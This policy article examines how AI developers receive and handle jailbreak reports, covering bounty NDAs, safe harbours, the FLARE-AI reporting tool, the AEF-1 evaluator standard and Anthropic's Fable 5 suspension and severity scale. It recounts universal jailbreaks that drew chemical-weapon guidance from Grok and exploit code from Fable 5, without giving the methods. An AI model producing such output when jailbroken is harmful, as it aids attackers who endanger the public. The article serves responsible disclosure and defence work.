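| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | programme open to anyone | until finder and company agree on timing | none |
| Anthropic, other | email address | no agreement to sign | none |
| OpenAI, biology | private bounty, by application | covers all findings | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, other | public bounty, only by exception | not specified | case by case |
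| Google | feedback button or legal complaint form | no agreement to sign | none |
| Meta | no route in its disclosure programme | none | none |
| SpaceXAI | email address | no agreement to sign | none |

Both private bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may say that they belong to it, but they can't describe a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it is fixed. In return, they get free access to a model with its current filters and permission to attack it. The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a temporary biology bounty, covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made that bounty ongoing and doubled the top reward.

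A student who fails to get in, or won't sign, can still email Anthropic, which invites reports of jailbreaks under its general disclosure policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention this route. But the student can't be sure of protection, because Anthropic's safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, and the policy excludes attacks on models. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that also excludes jailbreaks, though the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. The programme accepts attacks that hijack another person's AI agent if they work at least half the time.

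Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that Google's bounty program covers three of the company's four categories of prompt attack, but that reports of harmful content have to go elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the other routes and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Neither route gives them a place to explain how they got the answer, and Google doesn't promise to act on the report.

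### A report without an answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, using the company's address for problems with its models. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One, partly blacked out, gave clear step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply.

That doesn't prove that nobody read the report or that the company did nothing about it. But nine months later, Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested Grok and easily found universal jailbreaks.

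If a software maker ignores a report, the finder can set a deadline and then publish the flaw. Barton-Cooper could not responsibly do that, because anyone with a Grok account might have used the method the same day. The threat of publication, which made software makers respond, is therefore weakest for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper instead publicised SpaceXAI's silence but not the method, which embarrasses the company and gives would-be attackers very little information.

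Better-connected testers also have trouble. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. Gleave says they listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a repair. FAR.AI might benefit if outside testers had more influence, but the companies' written terms support the complaint. Anthropic, for example, decides what qualifies for its biology bounty at its "sole criteria and discretion", using a rubric that finders can't see.

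Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people who later sued the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability as evidence that liability worries them, though OpenAI later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI was concerned about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report because of them. An unanswered warning could also look worse in court than one the company had acted on.

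### What the secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. People can use a jailbreak as soon as somebody publishes it, and a report describing one may include the dangerous answers as well as the method. Details of the filters would help attackers avoid them, and the test questions would show people what information a weapon-maker needs.

There is some reason for secrecy even after a repair, because a narrow fix can leave related jailbreaks working. That is a reason to withhold the wording of the attack, but it doesn't justify stopping a finder from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took four months to fix it.

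The NDAs also leave unclear whether a finder may warn other developers. If the student joins one company's bounty, customers of the other vulnerable chatbots may stay at risk because the student has promised not to tell anybody. This secrecy protects the first company's reputation more than it protects the public.

Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), a software maker will soon have only 30 days between Anthropic's report of a serious flaw and publication. The same limit might not suit jailbreaks, which are harder to fix completely than software flaws, but that doesn't justify having no limit.

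Strict terms may also drive away people who find flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. They quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the NDA "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many experts stay away, but any expert who posts a working jailbreak publicly does the harm that the NDA was supposed to prevent.

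Paying people to report flaws may help somewhat. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional finding in OpenAI's general bug bounty can earn over three times the top reward for a biology jailbreak.

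### The proposal of 2025

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers, and that company policies often discouraged them. The same year, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) summarises the system's four parts.

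Finders would fill in a standard flaw report with the name of the system, the steps to reproduce the problem, the policy the model had violated and how often the bad answer appeared. A single screenshot would not show whether a model gives a harmful answer once or 900 times in 1,000 attempts.

Under the proposal, developers would offer a safe harbour, meaning they would promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless they had evidence that the researcher had broken their testing rules. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a company that read them broadly could threaten a researcher who was only testing. The promise would help, but a company could keep it and still close the researcher's account.

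Developers would also run bounties that covered safety problems as well as security flaws, and let people report anonymously and track the repair. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everybody it affected, including companies that had built products on the model. Sharing reports matters more for AI than for most software because an attack on one company's model often works on others.

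The proposal's broad definition of a flaw creates a difficulty because the public may need to hear immediately about what Transluce calls behavioural flaws. The centre could use one form for these and for security vulnerabilities if it applied different publication rules to each.

### What exists now

HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that it builds on the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The safe harbor protects researchers only when they test AI systems owned or controlled by a company that has adopted it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If a bank adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a researcher may need permission from both companies.

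Longpre and several of the same colleagues then built the reporting tool, FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from seven to 53. The researchers also consulted 49 experts, who disagreed about how long the form should be. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

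FLARE-AI has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting it. For other flaws, it produces a machine-readable report, and the finder chooses who receives it.

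Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, was still a demonstration when they released it on July 1, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations. One route leads to CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report, contact the affected companies and give the flaw a catalogue number (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*), but can't make a developer fix it.

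Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 12 would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. The recipients still do, but they don't all need the same details. The student could send developers the full jailbreak and tell an incident database only that one exists.

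A company that gives professional evaluators access to an unreleased model can refuse them next time, which puts their independence at risk. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, wrote the AEF-1 standard to protect that independence. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers can check its reports for confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings.

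AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Under its policy, Transluce may withhold advance notice from a company that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers, which gives developers a reason to treat outside testers well. But the policy also allows for NDAs that prevent Transluce from following its usual practice. So an evaluator can meet the standard and still have to keep quiet, though SecureBio's practice shows that some can negotiate better terms. The standard does little for the student, who has no invitation to test.

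### The Fable 5 case

Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. The controls began with Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak of Fable 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, meant for selected partners.

Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fable 5 returned with a new filter on July 1, which was 19 days after the shutdown.

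If this account is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the government overreacted. Anthropic has an interest in saying so. It also says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But on June 12 officials had to judge a three-day-old model without any agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was.

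Anthropic has since drafted a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, and sets the level by adding scores on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
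- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that adds no capability is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is the Log4j flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably score zero too. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but can't lower it.

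The discoverability score needs more work. The draft gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. That makes sense for deciding what to fix today, since a public jailbreak is more urgent, but other people can still find the confidential technique. A finder who emails the company could also get a lower rating than one who posts the same jailbreak on X, and would then earn less if rewards come to depend on the rating.

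Anthropic also opened the Fable 5 reporting programme, which lets people who find a jailbreak tell other companies about it too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme much more transparent than usual but object that it covers only cyberattacks. They think Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about biology because the government pressed it harder on cyberattacks, not because the risk is greater.

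### Whether the next finder would report

The shutdown showed that reporting a jailbreak could have a much larger effect than the finder intended. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and Amazon's cloud customers were among those who lost Fable 5. An engineer whose employer depends on a model might now hesitate before reporting a minor jailbreak in it. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so a report to the company may also reach officials. Some researchers will welcome that, but others, particularly those outside the US, may not.

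A developer has more to lose. If a company expects one in 50 serious reports to lead to a suspension that costs it $100 million, each serious report has an expected cost of $2 million, far more than any bounty. That gives the company a reason to test less or keep its testers quiet. Anthropic nevertheless responded to its suspension by inviting more reports, but it needed to reassure the government and its customers. A company that had not yet had a public crisis might choose differently.

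The effect depends largely on what companies are penalized for. They will want fewer reports if receiving one can lead to a shutdown, whereas a penalty for ignoring reports gives them a reason to read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Governments would still need the power to suspend a model that was helping attackers do grave harm, even if its developer had reported the problem promptly.

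### What the proposals offer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their NDAs, publish their severity rubrics, and accept reports all year on a wide range of harms. They also want developers to share jailbreaks and defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, tell the affected companies and governments, and arrange publication after a limited embargo. The table compares these proposals with the safe harbour and the reduced penalties.

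| Proposal | Finder | Maker | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA that lets finders describe their work after a repair or deadline | credit, and freedom to warn other developers | time to repair, but less control over bad news | learns which models had serious weaknesses |
| Published rubric with an independent appeal | can challenge a low rating | clearer reports, but less freedom to play them down | ratings that people can compare |
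| Safe harbour | less fear of a lawsuit | more reports, including poor ones | more weaknesses reach someone who can fix them |
| Independent clearing house | one report, with credit and a reward | warnings about jailbreaks first found in rivals' models | figures on how quickly each company repairs |
| Reduced penalties for prompt disclosure | a more willing recipient | less risk in looking for problems | earlier warnings, but milder punishment |

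Narrower NDAs are the best place to start. A company could change its terms this month without waiting for its rivals, and could still keep prompts and dangerous answers secret. Narrower terms would also let the student warn every affected developer, which the current bounties may forbid. A safe harbour is almost as easy to offer and protects the finder, but it doesn't ensure that anybody reads the report.

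The clearing house would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, but it is also the riskiest proposal. It would hold working attacks on all the leading models, so it would need security at least as good as the companies' own. The companies it graded would also pay for its bounties, so it would need some money from elsewhere. It could report how many serious jailbreaks it had sent to each company, including companies that never replied, and how many were still unfixed. That could put pressure on developers without revealing a dangerous method.
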